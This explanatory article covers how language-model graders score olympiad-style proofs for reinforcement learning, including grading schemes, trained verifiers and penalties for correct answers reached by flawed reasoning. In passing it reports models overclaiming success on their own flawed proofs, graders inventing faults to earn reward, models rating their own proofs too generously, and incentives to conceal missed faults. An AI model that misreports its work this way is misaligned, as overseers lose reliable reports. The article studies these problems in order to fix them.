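When Gemini 2.5 Pro graded solutions to 2025 olympiad problems in a single pass, its scores differed from those of human judges by an average of 2.32 points. Only 32% of its scores were within one point of the judges', whereas always giving the most common score would have achieved 56%. Adding a reference solution barely reduced the average error (to 2.27), but adding a grading scheme weighted by difficulty reduced it to 1.33 and raised the share within one point to 67%. On a second set of olympiad problems, the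 reference solution alone helped more, reducing the error from 1.76 to 1.58, and the scheme reduced it to 1.19.

Grading schemes can also come from comparing solutions. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* has GPT-5 solve each of about 16,000 problems several times and sorts the attempts by whether the answer is right. GPT-5 then compares the two groups and lists the differences as steps to encourage, pitfalls and bonuses. This method finds mistakes that models actually make, but because it sorts only by answer, the successful group can include solutions with flawed reasoning, and GPT-5 may mistake their flaws for good reasoning.

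A person writing a grading scheme by hand can follow the same outline by solving the problem in more than one way, giving points for results that every method needs, listing what earns no points, and testing the scheme on real solutions with a second grader.

### Rules for hard cases

Most disagreements come from a few recurring situations, and a scheme should settle them in advance.

**An error that does not affect the answer.** Published rules differ on how much credit to deduct. On the three-level scale, a minor error loses half the credit, whereas under Ma and colleagues' instructions, slips in arithmetic, notation or wording lose no credit unless they break the argument. A reasonable test is to correct the error and see whether the rest of the solution still works. In the earlier example, a solution finds −5 instead of 5, but only the absolute value matters. The error is minor if the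 sign was miscopied, but if an invalid method produced the −5, the solution lacks a valid derivation and should lose the credit for that step.

**A true step left unjustified.** The grader should deduct marks only once, according to how much is needed to justify the step. Ma and colleagues' automatic grader sometimes penalized the same error more than once. In one geometry proof, it treated all the later angle relations as unjustified because of a mislabeled point. Another solution lost several checkpoints and also received a general deduction for a single conceptual error. Their instructions for writing grading schemes allow only the largest applicable deduction. It also helps to grade later steps as if the gap had been filled, as with follow-through marks.

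**A pattern checked on a few cases** earns no credit as proof of a general claim. A solution could prove the earlier claim that n² + n is always even by treating odd n and even n separately, because every whole number is one or the other. Individual cases can still earn points where the problem needs an example, such as one showing that a maximum is reached.

**A solution may use a valid method that the scheme doesn't list.** Scottish marking instructions therefore have two parts. An illustrative scheme covers common methods, and a generic scheme explains what each mark is for, so that examiners can apply it to an unfamiliar method. Ma and colleagues' grading prompt similarly has the grader match each step to the checkpoint with the same logical role. If a scheme lists several methods, the grader scores each separately and takes the highest total.

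RefGrader's prompt sets four conditions for crediting an alternative main step. The step must make the problem solvable in an equivalent way, the later steps must still follow from it, it must not contradict the reference solution, and the solution must develop it in full. An incomplete alternative gets no credit, even if its central idea is right. This is harsh, since a half-finished standard solution would get partial credit, but it spares the grader from judging how much progress an unfamiliar argument had made. Giving points for results instead of steps reduces this difficulty. In one olympiad problem about a bound, the official scheme gave partial credit according to the strength of the bound the student proved, while the model-written scheme gave it for steps in the official solution.

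**An error that the solution later corrects.** Human graders assess the final argument. Ma and colleagues' automatic grader often also counted abandoned attempts, and could give a score near zero to a solution that restarted and ended with a valid proof. A grader should ignore anything the solution clearly withdraws. If the solution offers several proofs without withdrawing any, Ma and colleagues' instructions are to grade the best one and to deduct points if the proofs contradict each other, for example by capping the score at 5 out of 7. Without the deduction, a policy could offer several incompatible arguments and get full credit for whichever one worked.

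**A lemma stated without proof** should earn nothing, unless it is a well-known theorem that the solution applies correctly. Model-written grading schemes often gave points for such lemmas, and the experts who reviewed the schemes considered this the most significant fault. Savitt, a former Putnam grader, says that citing a named theorem without proof is generally fine. Ma and colleagues suggest that the models writing proofs ask whether a theorem is famous enough to have a Wikipedia page. Shao and colleagues are stricter, and withhold a score of 1 from a solution that cites a result from a paper without proving it. Their wording leaves unclear whether textbook theorems need proof, so anyone who adopts it should list the results that don't.

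### One problem on three scales

The scales can rank the same solutions differently. Consider the problem of finding every prime p for which p² + 2 is also prime. The answer is 3, which gives 11. Any other prime is one more or one less than a multiple of 3, so p = 3k ± 1, and

p² + 2 = 9k² ± 6k + 3 = 3(3k² ± 2k + 1)

This is a multiple of 3 and greater than 3, so it is not prime. Here are three flawed correct solutions:

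- Pattern: "The primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 give 6, 11, 27, 51 and 123. Only 11 is prime, so p = 3."
- Outline: "If p is not divisible by 3, then p² + 2 is divisible by 3, so it is not prime. Therefore p = 3."
- Slip: the full proof above, but with 9k² ± 3k + 3 = 3(3k² ± k + 1) in place of the correct expansion.

For the 0–10 scale, suppose the scheme gives 2 points for checking that 3 works, 2 for separating 3 from the primes not divisible by 3, 5 for proving that p² + 2 is divisible by 3 for those primes, and 1 for noting that it is greater than 3. The scheme gives no points for claims without proof, and it doesn't deduct points for slips if the argument still holds after they are corrected. The 0–7 scores use the general descriptions in the table above.

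| Solution | Three levels | 0–7 | 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Outline | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Slip | 0.5 | 6 | 10 |

The three-level scale gives the outline and the slip the same score, although the outline lacks the main proof and the slip needs only one coefficient changed. The 0–10 scheme gives the outline and the pattern the same score because it gives no credit for the unproved claim about divisibility. Only the 0–7 scale gives all three different scores.

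The 0–10 result depends on how the scheme divides its points. If the 5 points for divisibility were split into 2 for the claim and 3 for its proof, the outline would rise to 4 out of 10, but the scheme would then give credit for stating a lemma without proving it. The three-level result depends on the grader. A grader who considers the missing algebra a severe omission would give the outline 0, a drop of half the scale, while the same doubt on the 0–7 scale would probably lower the score from 4 to 3.

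## Building and testing the grader

The policy writes far more solutions than experts can read, and training needs a score for each one, so a language model usually assigns the levels of credit. Developers can instruct a general-purpose model to do this, or train a grader on solutions that experts have already scored. DeepSeekMath-V2 (Shao et al., November 2025) describes a trained grader in detail.

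### Learning from expert scores

The team collected 17,503 proof problems from an online archive of mathematics contests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematicians then gave each proof in a random sample a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader receives a problem and a proof, but no reference solution. It writes an analysis that lists the proof's faults and ends with a score.

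Reinforcement learning trains the grader much as it trains a policy, except that each attempt is an analysis of a proof. If the analysis follows the required format, its reward is

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

For a proof that experts scored 0.5, a prediction of 0.5 earns a reward of 1, and a prediction of 0 or 1 earns 0.5. Predicting 1 for a proof that experts scored 0 earns nothing. Always predicting 0.5 guarantees a reward of at least 0.5, but a grader with evidence about a proof's quality can do better. If a proof has a 70% chance of deserving 1 and a 30% chance of deserving 0, predicting 1 earns 0.7 on average, compared with 0.5 for predicting 0.5.

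### Checking the faults as well as the score

This reward depends only on the score, so the grader can receive it for a false analysis. For example, the earlier proof that 3 is the only prime p for which p² + 2 is also prime has an expert score of 0.5 in the version with one wrong coefficient. The grader could miss that error, write that the proof leaves out p = 2, and still receive the full reward by giving 0.5. The proof does cover p = 2, because 2 is one less than 3. With only three possible scores, a random guess also matches the expert score a third of the time.

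Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check the faults (they call it a meta-verifier). Experts rated the grader's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults existed and justified the score, and the fault checker learned to predict these ratings. The grader's reward then became

format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × quality of the analysis

where the format term is 1 or 0 and the fault checker supplies the quality. Because the terms multiply, a right score backed by an invented fault can now earn 0. In the end, one model learned both tasks.

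On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. The fault checker's ratings measured this quality and were also part of the training reward, so the grader may partly have learned to get higher ratings without writing better analyses. Expert ratings of the new analyses would be stronger evidence of improvement.

A later experiment suggests that rewarding a grader for good reasons also improves its verdicts. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter grader on expert-annotated proofs from university mathematics. When the reward depended only on the verdict, the grader rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs in a held-out set. When the reward also covered the reasons, it rejected 72.1%, and it accepted about the same share of valid proofs (66.1%, compared with 65.5%). The held-out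 set had only 94 proofs, so the improvement is fewer than five proofs.

### Labelling new proofs automatically

As a policy improves, the faults in its proofs become harder to find, and the grader needs new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling as follows:

1. The grader writes several independent analyses of a proof.
2. The fault checker examines each analysis that reports a fault, several times over. The analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it.
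3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no analysis contains a confirmed fault, the proof gets a 1.
5. The team discards any other proof or sends it to an expert.

The procedure needs both repeated analyses and a fault checker. Suppose a single analysis has a 10% chance of finding a subtle fault. If the analyses are independent, 64 of them will almost certainly find it at least once. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of reporting a fault in a sound proof, 64 analyses of a sound proof will produce at least one false alarm 96% of the time. The fault checker can remove most false alarms because checking a named fault is easier than finding one.

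In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao's team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments, but gives no rate of agreement. The procedure fails when a proof has a fault that the grader misses on every check. It then labels the proof 1, and the grader trains on its own mistake.

### Rewarding honest self-assessment

The policy started as a copy of the trained grader, and the grader's score served as its reward. When the policy had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim success even where the grader easily found faults. Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the assessment too:

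reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The assessment score is 1 − |the policy's rating − the grader's score|, multiplied by the fault checker's rating of the written assessment. If a proof deserves 0.5 and the policy rates it 0.5 for good reasons, the reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1, or 0.62. If the policy gives the same proof a perfect 1, the reward is at most 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5, or 0.50. It would probably be lower, because the fault checker should give a poor rating to an assessment that misses the fault.

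The table gives the highest possible reward for each combination.

| Grader's score for the proof | Policy rates it 0 | Policy rates it 0.5 | Policy rates it 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

Honest assessment increases the reward in every row, but a better proof increases it more. A policy cannot get a high reward by writing bad proofs and admitting that they are bad, since the maximum reward for doing so is 0.24. The assessment also provides a training signal on problems the policy cannot solve. If all eight proofs in a group score 0, the proof scores alone provide no signal, but the policy still gets a higher reward for admitting failure than for claiming success.

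But the reward measures honesty against the grader's score, which can be wrong. If the grader misses a real fault and gives the proof a 1, a policy that reports the fault and rates its proof 0.5 earns at most 0.88, while one that does not report it can earn 1.

Experts graded the finished model's work on recent contests, and the team published the results in 2025. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four of six and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. These results required a long search in which the model wrote 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks. The grading was accurate enough to guide this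 search, but the results don't show how much the fault checker or the self-assessment reward contributed.

### Finding flaws behind right answers

When problems have final answers, a program can check the answers first, so the grader only has to find the flawed solutions among those with right answers. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a test for this task, FlawedPositiveBench, from the solutions with right answers in an existing collection where errors are marked. They report recall, the share of flawed solutions that the grader flags, and precision, the share of flagged solutions that are flawed.

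| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 50.0% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a step scorer | 74.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.1% | 90.8% |
| Ding and colleagues' 4B detector | 87.5% | 91.4% |

Qwen3-4B-Instruct detected almost every flaw, but about three in ten of the solutions it flagged were sound. Over-critical models like this one often flagged trivial issues, such as a fraction not in lowest terms. Qwen3-32B was more accurate but too slow to check every solution during training, so the team trained the 4-billion-parameter model to check them instead.

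To create training data, the team had models of various sizes solve mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B then marked the first error in each solution that had the right answer. It did this three times for each solution, and the team kept only the solutions where all three results matched.

The detector earns 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. When it correctly flags a solution as wrong, it also loses the number of steps between its predicted error and the marked one, divided by the total number of steps. Suppose a ten-step solution has its error in step 4. Flagging step 4 earns 1, flagging step 7 earns 0.7, and passing the solution earns −1. A lucky guess that the solution is wrong therefore earns less than finding the error. This scoring addresses invented faults with fewer resources than training a fault checker, but the detector can still flag the right step for the wrong reason.

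The detector slightly outperformed Qwen3-32B, the model that had labelled its training data. Ding and colleagues used the detector to penalize solutions that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning. This added less than 20% to policy training time, and the policy performed better than when the untrained 4B model served as the detector.

### What to show the grader

A general-purpose model can grade without further training, but its accuracy depends on what it is given. Ma and colleagues tested this on ProofBench, their set of 435 expert-scored proofs for 145 competition problems. The table shows the average difference between the model's scores and the experts' scores, in points out of 7.

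| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |

The marking scheme helped most. Adding the reference solution to it improved only the scores o3 gave. Without either, o3 gave weak proofs (those that deserved 0 to 2 points) an average of 1.7 points too many.

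At NVIDIA, Mahdavi and colleagues found that marking schemes helped much less when graders only had to judge proofs right or wrong. With one set of instructions, adding a marking scheme raised the share of accepted proofs that were right from 22.9% to 24.5%. One explanation is that a marking scheme mainly specifies how much credit a partial argument deserves, which matters less for a verdict of right or wrong. Ma's experts had used the same schemes, so a grader given them also had the experts' rules for dividing the points. This explanation is a conjecture, because the studies also used different models and proofs.

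Pass-or-fail grading may also work with less capable models. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that a model does not have to be strong to grade olympiad proofs as pass or fail if it has a reference solution.

The grader's instructions can matter more than the reference material. In the NVIDIA tests, a 30-billion-parameter model with general instructions accepted nearly all the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With stricter instructions, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of all the proofs it accepted were correct. Reinforcement learning on expert-labelled proofs removed most of the difference in performance between two sets of proof-specific instructions.

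That training may not have made the grader better at mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues also tested it on an equal mix of right and wrong solutions to problems with final answers. After training, 63% of the solutions it accepted had the right answer, compared with 60% before, a difference within the normal variation between runs. They suspect the grader mainly learned to notice missing justifications and to be stricter.

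A model used as a grader can be biased toward its own work. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.42 points too many on average, but scored o3's proofs about right. DeepSeek-R1 also overrated its own proofs, while o3 did not. A grader from the same family as the policy therefore needs a separate check.

### Grading more than once

Taking the median of five o3 scores lowered the average error on ProofBench from 0.98 to 0.93 points. In the NVIDIA study, using more judgments per proof, up to about 32, helped graders pick the best of several proofs.

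Running the grader repeatedly does little to correct errors that it makes every time. Kong and colleagues accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks by their trained grader. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0% and lowered the share of valid proofs accepted from 81.4% to 79.4%. If the checks had been independent, only about 19% of valid proofs and almost no invalid ones would have passed all eight. But 15% of invalid proofs still passed, so most of the grader's errors were consistent across checks.

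Varying a grader's instructions makes it more likely to catch different errors. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found that graders often repeat a flawed argument and approve it, or fill in a missing justification without counting it as a gap. One of their prompts uses this tendency by telling the grader to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

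Their final method makes twelve calls using eight different prompts, which cover things like the use of theorems and the logic of each step. It accepts a proof if at least eight of the twelve verdicts are positive. On ProofBench, this raised the balanced accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. Three repeated runs gave the same verdict on 92.0% of proofs, up from 76.8%.

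Repeated grading can also show which criteria in a marking scheme give usable scores. Suppose a grader judges two solutions five times each. On one criterion, it passes the first solution every time and the second never, a clear difference. On another, it passes the first solution three times and the second twice, which could easily be chance. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep only criteria of the first kind in the training reward.

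They estimate how far the variation in a criterion's verdicts comes from real differences between solutions. If this share is φ for single verdicts, then for the average of K verdicts it is

Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

With φ = 0.2, the share is 20% for one verdict and 56% for the average of five. The method keeps a criterion if this share is probably at least half. With five verdicts, the share reaches half when φ is 1/6.

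The evidence comes from medicine, law, finance and other professional fields, not mathematics. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, verdicts were unstable for more than 40% of the criteria. Filtering raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's score from 46.2% to 49.7%, and using more than five verdicts added little.

A grader can give consistent verdicts that are wrong. Yin and colleagues found that making the grader always choose its most probable next word made its verdicts more consistent, but reduced their agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with normal sampling at high reasoning effort.

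### Tests of graders in 2026

Recent tests show that graders still make many errors on difficult proofs, and that they can reach the right verdict through a wrong analysis. Kong and colleagues had experts label 888 proofs in undergraduate and graduate mathematics. The experts read each proof to the end, because the first error is often harmless and the fatal one comes later. The table shows results for four models available in July 2026. In the last column, a rejection counts as correct only if the model also identifies the right errors and gives sound reasons.

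| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected, with reasons assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 make opposite kinds of error. In the team's error analysis, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about conventional omissions or harmless notation. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the invalid proofs. On a set of matched problems, models that wrote better proofs were also better at rejecting invalid ones but tended to accept fewer valid ones, so the best problem solver may not be the best grader.

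The mix of training examples also affects strictness. When the team added more difficult proofs, most of them invalid, their own grader rejected more valid and invalid proofs alike, and accepted only 56.8% of the valid ones. They then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections and added the repaired versions as valid examples, which raised the acceptance rate for valid proofs to 81.4%.

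Testers can also plant errors themselves, so they know where each error is and how many points it should lose. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used this method to create 48 flawed solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Two experts gave the same score out of 7 to 58% of the solutions and were within one point on 85%. On a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, the experts reached 0.76, higher than any of the 20 models tested. Because the test used only six problems, its ranking of models may not hold for other mathematics. Planted errors may also differ from those a policy makes.

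A test set can also reward graders for using cues other than the reasoning. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that rejected every proof for a problem containing the word "triangle" and accepted other proofs only if they contained a line of three dashes. The rule was right on 65% of a large set of human-labelled proofs, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. It did this well because models in that set often failed at geometry, and the models that wrote the most correct proofs happened to separate sections with dashes. A fairer test includes both correct and incorrect solutions to each problem from each model.

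### When flaws become rare

A grader's precision depends on the share of solutions that are flawed. Suppose that, among solutions with correct answers, a detector flags 91% of those with flawed reasoning and wrongly flags 6% of those with sound reasoning. The results for Ding and colleagues' detector would imply roughly these rates if 30% of the solutions were flawed. The table applies these rates to 10,000 correct answers as the policy improves.

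| Share flawed | Flawed solutions flagged | Sound solutions flagged | Share of penalties that fall on flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,730 | 420 | 87% |
| 10% | 910 | 540 | 63% |
| 5% | 455 | 570 | 44% |
| 1% | 91 | 594 | 13% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. If f is the share of solutions that are flawed, r is recall and e is the false-reject rate, the last column is

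rf / (rf + e(1 − f))

When 5% of solutions are flawed, most penalties fall on sound solutions. Catching every flaw would raise the share of justified penalties only from 44% to 47%. Bringing that share back to 87% would require cutting the false-reject rate from 6% to about 0.7%.

The harm from these false rejects depends on their pattern. Random ones mostly add noise to training. But if the detector regularly rejects unsimplified fractions or brief explanations, the policy learns to avoid them even when they are correct.

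The table is also too optimistic because it holds recall fixed at 91%. Training removes the flaws that the detector catches, so the remaining flaws are increasingly those it misses. In the extreme case, a policy that starts with 30% flawed solutions stops making every kind of error that the detector recognizes. Of the original 3,000 flawed solutions, 270 remain, or about 4% of the total. The detector now catches none of them and penalizes only sound solutions.

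On very hard problems the danger is false accepts, because few solutions are right. Mahdavi and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 48 proofs of two difficult olympiad problems. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven, which gave it an accuracy of 85%. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgments prevented the false accepts. If 2% of such proofs were right, and the grader accepted all of those and seven in 48 of the wrong ones, only about 12% of the accepted proofs would be right.

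*LemmaBench* (2026), which uses lemmas from research papers, is a less extreme case. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that a model had judged correct and confirmed 67% to 83% of them, depending on which model wrote the proofs.

A grader has to improve along with the policy. Shao and colleagues retrained their grader at the start of each round, using proofs from the latest policy. Even without retraining, developers can have experts periodically read a fresh sample of the policy's solutions. The experts can measure precision by reading only the solutions the grader flagged, but to find out what it misses, they also need to read some that it passed.

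## Setting the reward for a correct answer with flawed reasoning

Once a grader can flag correct answers with flawed reasoning, developers have to decide how much to reward them. Full credit teaches the policy to repeat the flawed reasoning. Scoring these answers as wrong removes that incentive, but on a hard problem they may be the only correct answers the policy produces, leaving it nothing to learn from. Partial credit is a middle option. Ding and colleagues' FAPO study found it useful early in training, but a later theoretical study showed that it can hinder a policy's learning.

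### Flawed solutions during ordinary training

Ding and colleagues first measured how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning. They had three models solve problems from a mathematics training set: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had not been trained with reinforcement learning, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the small reasoning model Qwen3-1.7B. They then used Qwen3-32B to judge the reasoning, and it found flaws in the reasoning for 20% to 40% of the correct answers, depending on which model had solved the problems.

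They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ordinary outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. At that share, if right answers rise from 20% to 60% of all solutions, right answers with flawed reasoning rise from 6% to 18%. Wen and colleagues saw a slow improvement in a different training run, so the share may not always stay constant, but neither run shows an outcome reward eliminating flawed reasoning.

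The policy was rewarded for one flawed solution that reached the correct answer by coincidence. In the problem, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set of positive integers whose largest element is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to find the sum of the elements of A. There are 2ᵃ⁻¹ sets with largest element a, so the solution is to write 2,024 as a sum of different powers of 2. This gives A = {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, whose sum is 55. The policy miscounted the sets, assumed that A was {1, 2, ..., n}, and found that n = 10 gave too few sets and n = 11 too many. It still chose n = 10, which gave the correct answer because 1 + 2 + ... + 10 is also 55.

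Flawed solutions might still help a model learn to produce sound ones. Ding and colleagues sorted problems by how often a model solved them. Correct answers had flawed reasoning most often on problems the model rarely solved, and much less often on problems it usually solved. They treat the sorted problems as a picture of learning over time and call flawed solutions "stepping stones". But the comparison is between different problems, and hard problems would show the same pattern even if no flawed solution ever led to a sound one.

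A training trial gives more direct evidence. Qwen3-32B served as the detector, and flawed solutions with correct answers received the same reward as wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose more slowly at first than under the outcome reward, but later became clearly higher. Rewarding flawed solutions therefore seems to speed up early learning but limit what the policy learns later.

### A penalty that changes direction

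Ding and colleagues wanted a reward that would encourage flawed solutions early and discourage them later, without anyone having to decide when to switch. Their rule subtracts a penalty L from the reward of a flawed correct solution:

- complete solution: 1
- flawed correct solution: 1 − L
- wrong answer: −1

With L = 0, the reward is the ordinary outcome reward, and with L = 2, a correct answer with flawed reasoning gets the same reward as a wrong answer. Using −1 instead of 0 for a wrong answer makes no difference to GRPO, because it rescales the rewards in each group.

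The penalty stays fixed, but its effect depends on the rest of the group. Let c, f and w be the shares of complete, flawed and wrong solutions, so that c + f + w = 1. The mean reward is

mean = c + (1 − L)f − w

Training discourages flawed solutions when their reward is below the mean:

1 − L < c + (1 − L)f − w

Moving the term with f to the left, and using 1 − f = c + w, gives

(1 − L)(c + w) < c − w

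which simplifies to 2w < L(c + w), or

c/w > 2/L − 1

The share of flawed solutions drops out because they all earn the same reward. A flawed solution's reward is above the group's mean exactly when it is above the mean reward of the complete and wrong solutions.

With L = 1, Ding and colleagues' default, complete solutions receive 1, flawed ones 0 and wrong ones −1, so a flawed solution's advantage turns negative when complete solutions outnumber wrong ones. In a group of eight with one complete solution, two flawed and five wrong, the mean reward is (1 + 0 − 5)/8 = −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so each flawed solution has an advantage of 0.5/0.71, or about +0.71. In a later group with four complete, two flawed and two wrong, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83, so each flawed solution has an advantage of about −0.30.

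The table shows the advantage of a flawed solution in these two groups and two others.

| Complete, flawed, wrong | L = 0 (full credit) | L = 1 | L = 2 (scored as wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 5 | +1.29 | +1.29 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 5 | +1.29 | +0.71 | −0.38 |
| 4, 2, 2 | +0.58 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| 6, 2, 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.73 |

The first row helps explain the slow start in the trial. When no solution is complete, scoring flawed ones as wrong leaves the group without a training signal. The same row shows a weakness in partial credit. The group has only flawed and wrong solutions, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so any L below 2 gives the flawed ones an advantage of +1.29, the same as complete solutions would have earned in their place. The size of the penalty matters only when a group contains all three kinds of solution. Dr. GRPO skips the division, so it would keep the discount,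 and the advantage in the first group would fall from 1.25 at L = 0 to 0.625 at L = 1.

Ding and colleagues describe the switch as a move from a "warm-up" stage of training to a "refinement" stage. But the calculation is separate for each group, so the switch happens problem by problem. Even after a policy has mastered easy problems, training still pushes it toward flawed solutions on problems it mostly gets wrong.

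The rule is easier to apply to other rewards if the reward for a flawed solution is placed on a scale where a wrong answer is 0 and a complete solution is 1. If the flawed solution's position is k, training discourages it once complete solutions make up more than a fraction k of the complete and wrong solutions combined. For L = 1, k is one half. *StructReward* (2026), a method for reasoning about images, gives 0.25 for the right answer and, only if the answer is right, up to 0.75 for reasoning. Ignoring its small terms for format and consistency, a right answer whose reasoning scores zero has k = 0.25. Training starts to discourage such an answer when there is more than one complete solution for every three wrong ones, much earlier than under Ding and colleagues' default.

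Ding and colleagues derive a second threshold. When c/w exceeds 4/L − 1, the penalty makes the standard deviation of the rewards larger than it would be under an outcome reward. They conclude that the advantages of complete and flawed solutions shrink, which steadies training. Their formula for the standard deviation is right, but the conclusion does not follow, because the penalty also lowers the mean. In a group of six complete solutions, one flawed and one wrong, with L = 1, the standard deviation rises from 0.66 to 0.70, but the advantage of a complete solution grows from +0.38 to +0.54, and that of the flawed one goes from +0.38 to −0.90. The smoother training curves they observed therefore need another explanation.

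### How large the penalty should be

Ding and colleagues tested four settings with the 7-billion-parameter policy:

| Complete solutions per wrong one at the switch | L, from the formula | Reward for a flawed solution | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | 0 | 1 | 32.1 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 34.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 36.8 |
| 1/2 | 4/3 | −1/3 | 39.6 |

The second and third columns differ from the published table, which gives L as 1/3 in the second row and −1/3 in the last. The paper's formula, L = 2/(c/w + 1), gives 2/3 and 4/3. The published figures match the reward, 1 − L, so the table appears to list the reward instead of L in those two rows. A penalty of −1/3 would also make no sense, since it would give a flawed solution a reward of 4/3, more than a complete one receives. Anyone reproducing the experiment from the table alone could train the policy to prefer flawed solutions.

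On this reading, the scores rise each time the credit for flawed solutions falls. Ding and colleagues call the penalty "parameter-free" in their abstract because a rule of thumb (switch when complete solutions outnumber wrong ones) fixes L at 1. But the harsher setting scored 2.8 points more than the default, which scored 4.7 points more than the outcome reward. They say in their appendix that the best performance requires tuning L.

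The table has no row for L = 2, which would score flawed solutions as wrong. Training with that reward beat ordinary training in the earlier trial, but that trial used a different detector, so its result can't be used for the missing row. The best reward for a flawed solution could be −1/3, −1 or something in between. The table also gives only one score per setting and doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary, so the order of the settings is more informative than the size of the differences between them.

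A larger penalty also makes the detector's mistakes more harmful. If the detector wrongly flags one of the complete solutions in the group of four complete, two flawed and two wrong, that solution's advantage is −0.16 with L = 1, −0.41 with L = 4/3 and −0.77 with L = 2, compared with +0.58 under an outcome reward. A developer whose detector is less precise than Ding and colleagues' would have reason to choose a milder penalty than the one that worked best for them.

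### Results with a larger policy

With Qwen2.5-32B as the policy, penalizing flawed solutions improved accuracy on all six benchmarks that Ding and colleagues report.

| Benchmark | Outcome reward | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9 | 42.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5 | 33.5 |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 85.0 | 91.6 |
| MATH | 72.8 | 74.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 28.6 | 33.6 |
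| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.0 | 53.1 |
| Average | 51.0 | 54.8 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of 3.5 points is about one problem. The consistency across benchmarks is more persuasive than any single row. Training used only mathematics problems, so the programming and science results are some evidence that the benefit carries over to other subjects.

The penalty is supposed to improve the reasoning as well as the answers. To test this, Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-32B judge the reasoning behind correct answers, and had people read 20 correct answers from each policy on each of three benchmarks.

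| Benchmark | Flawed share, judged by Qwen3-32B | Flawed, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.5% → 7.1% | 4 of 20 → 2 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.9% → 1.7% | 1 of 20 → 0 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 45.7% → 42.0% | 10 of 20 → 7 of 20 |

(The arrows run from the policy trained with an outcome reward to the one trained with the penalty.)

Qwen3-32B produced the automatic figures and also labelled the detector's training data. If Qwen3-32B tends to miss a certain kind of flaw, the detector probably misses it too, so training does not penalize that flaw and the evaluation does not count it. Part of the fall from 15.5% to 7.1% could therefore be a shift from flaws the model detects to flaws it misses.

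The human checks are independent of that model and point in the same direction, but they are small. In total, people found flaws in 15 of 60 solutions from the first policy and 9 of 60 from the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The accuracy scores are better evidence because they depend on an answer key, not on anyone's view of the reasoning.

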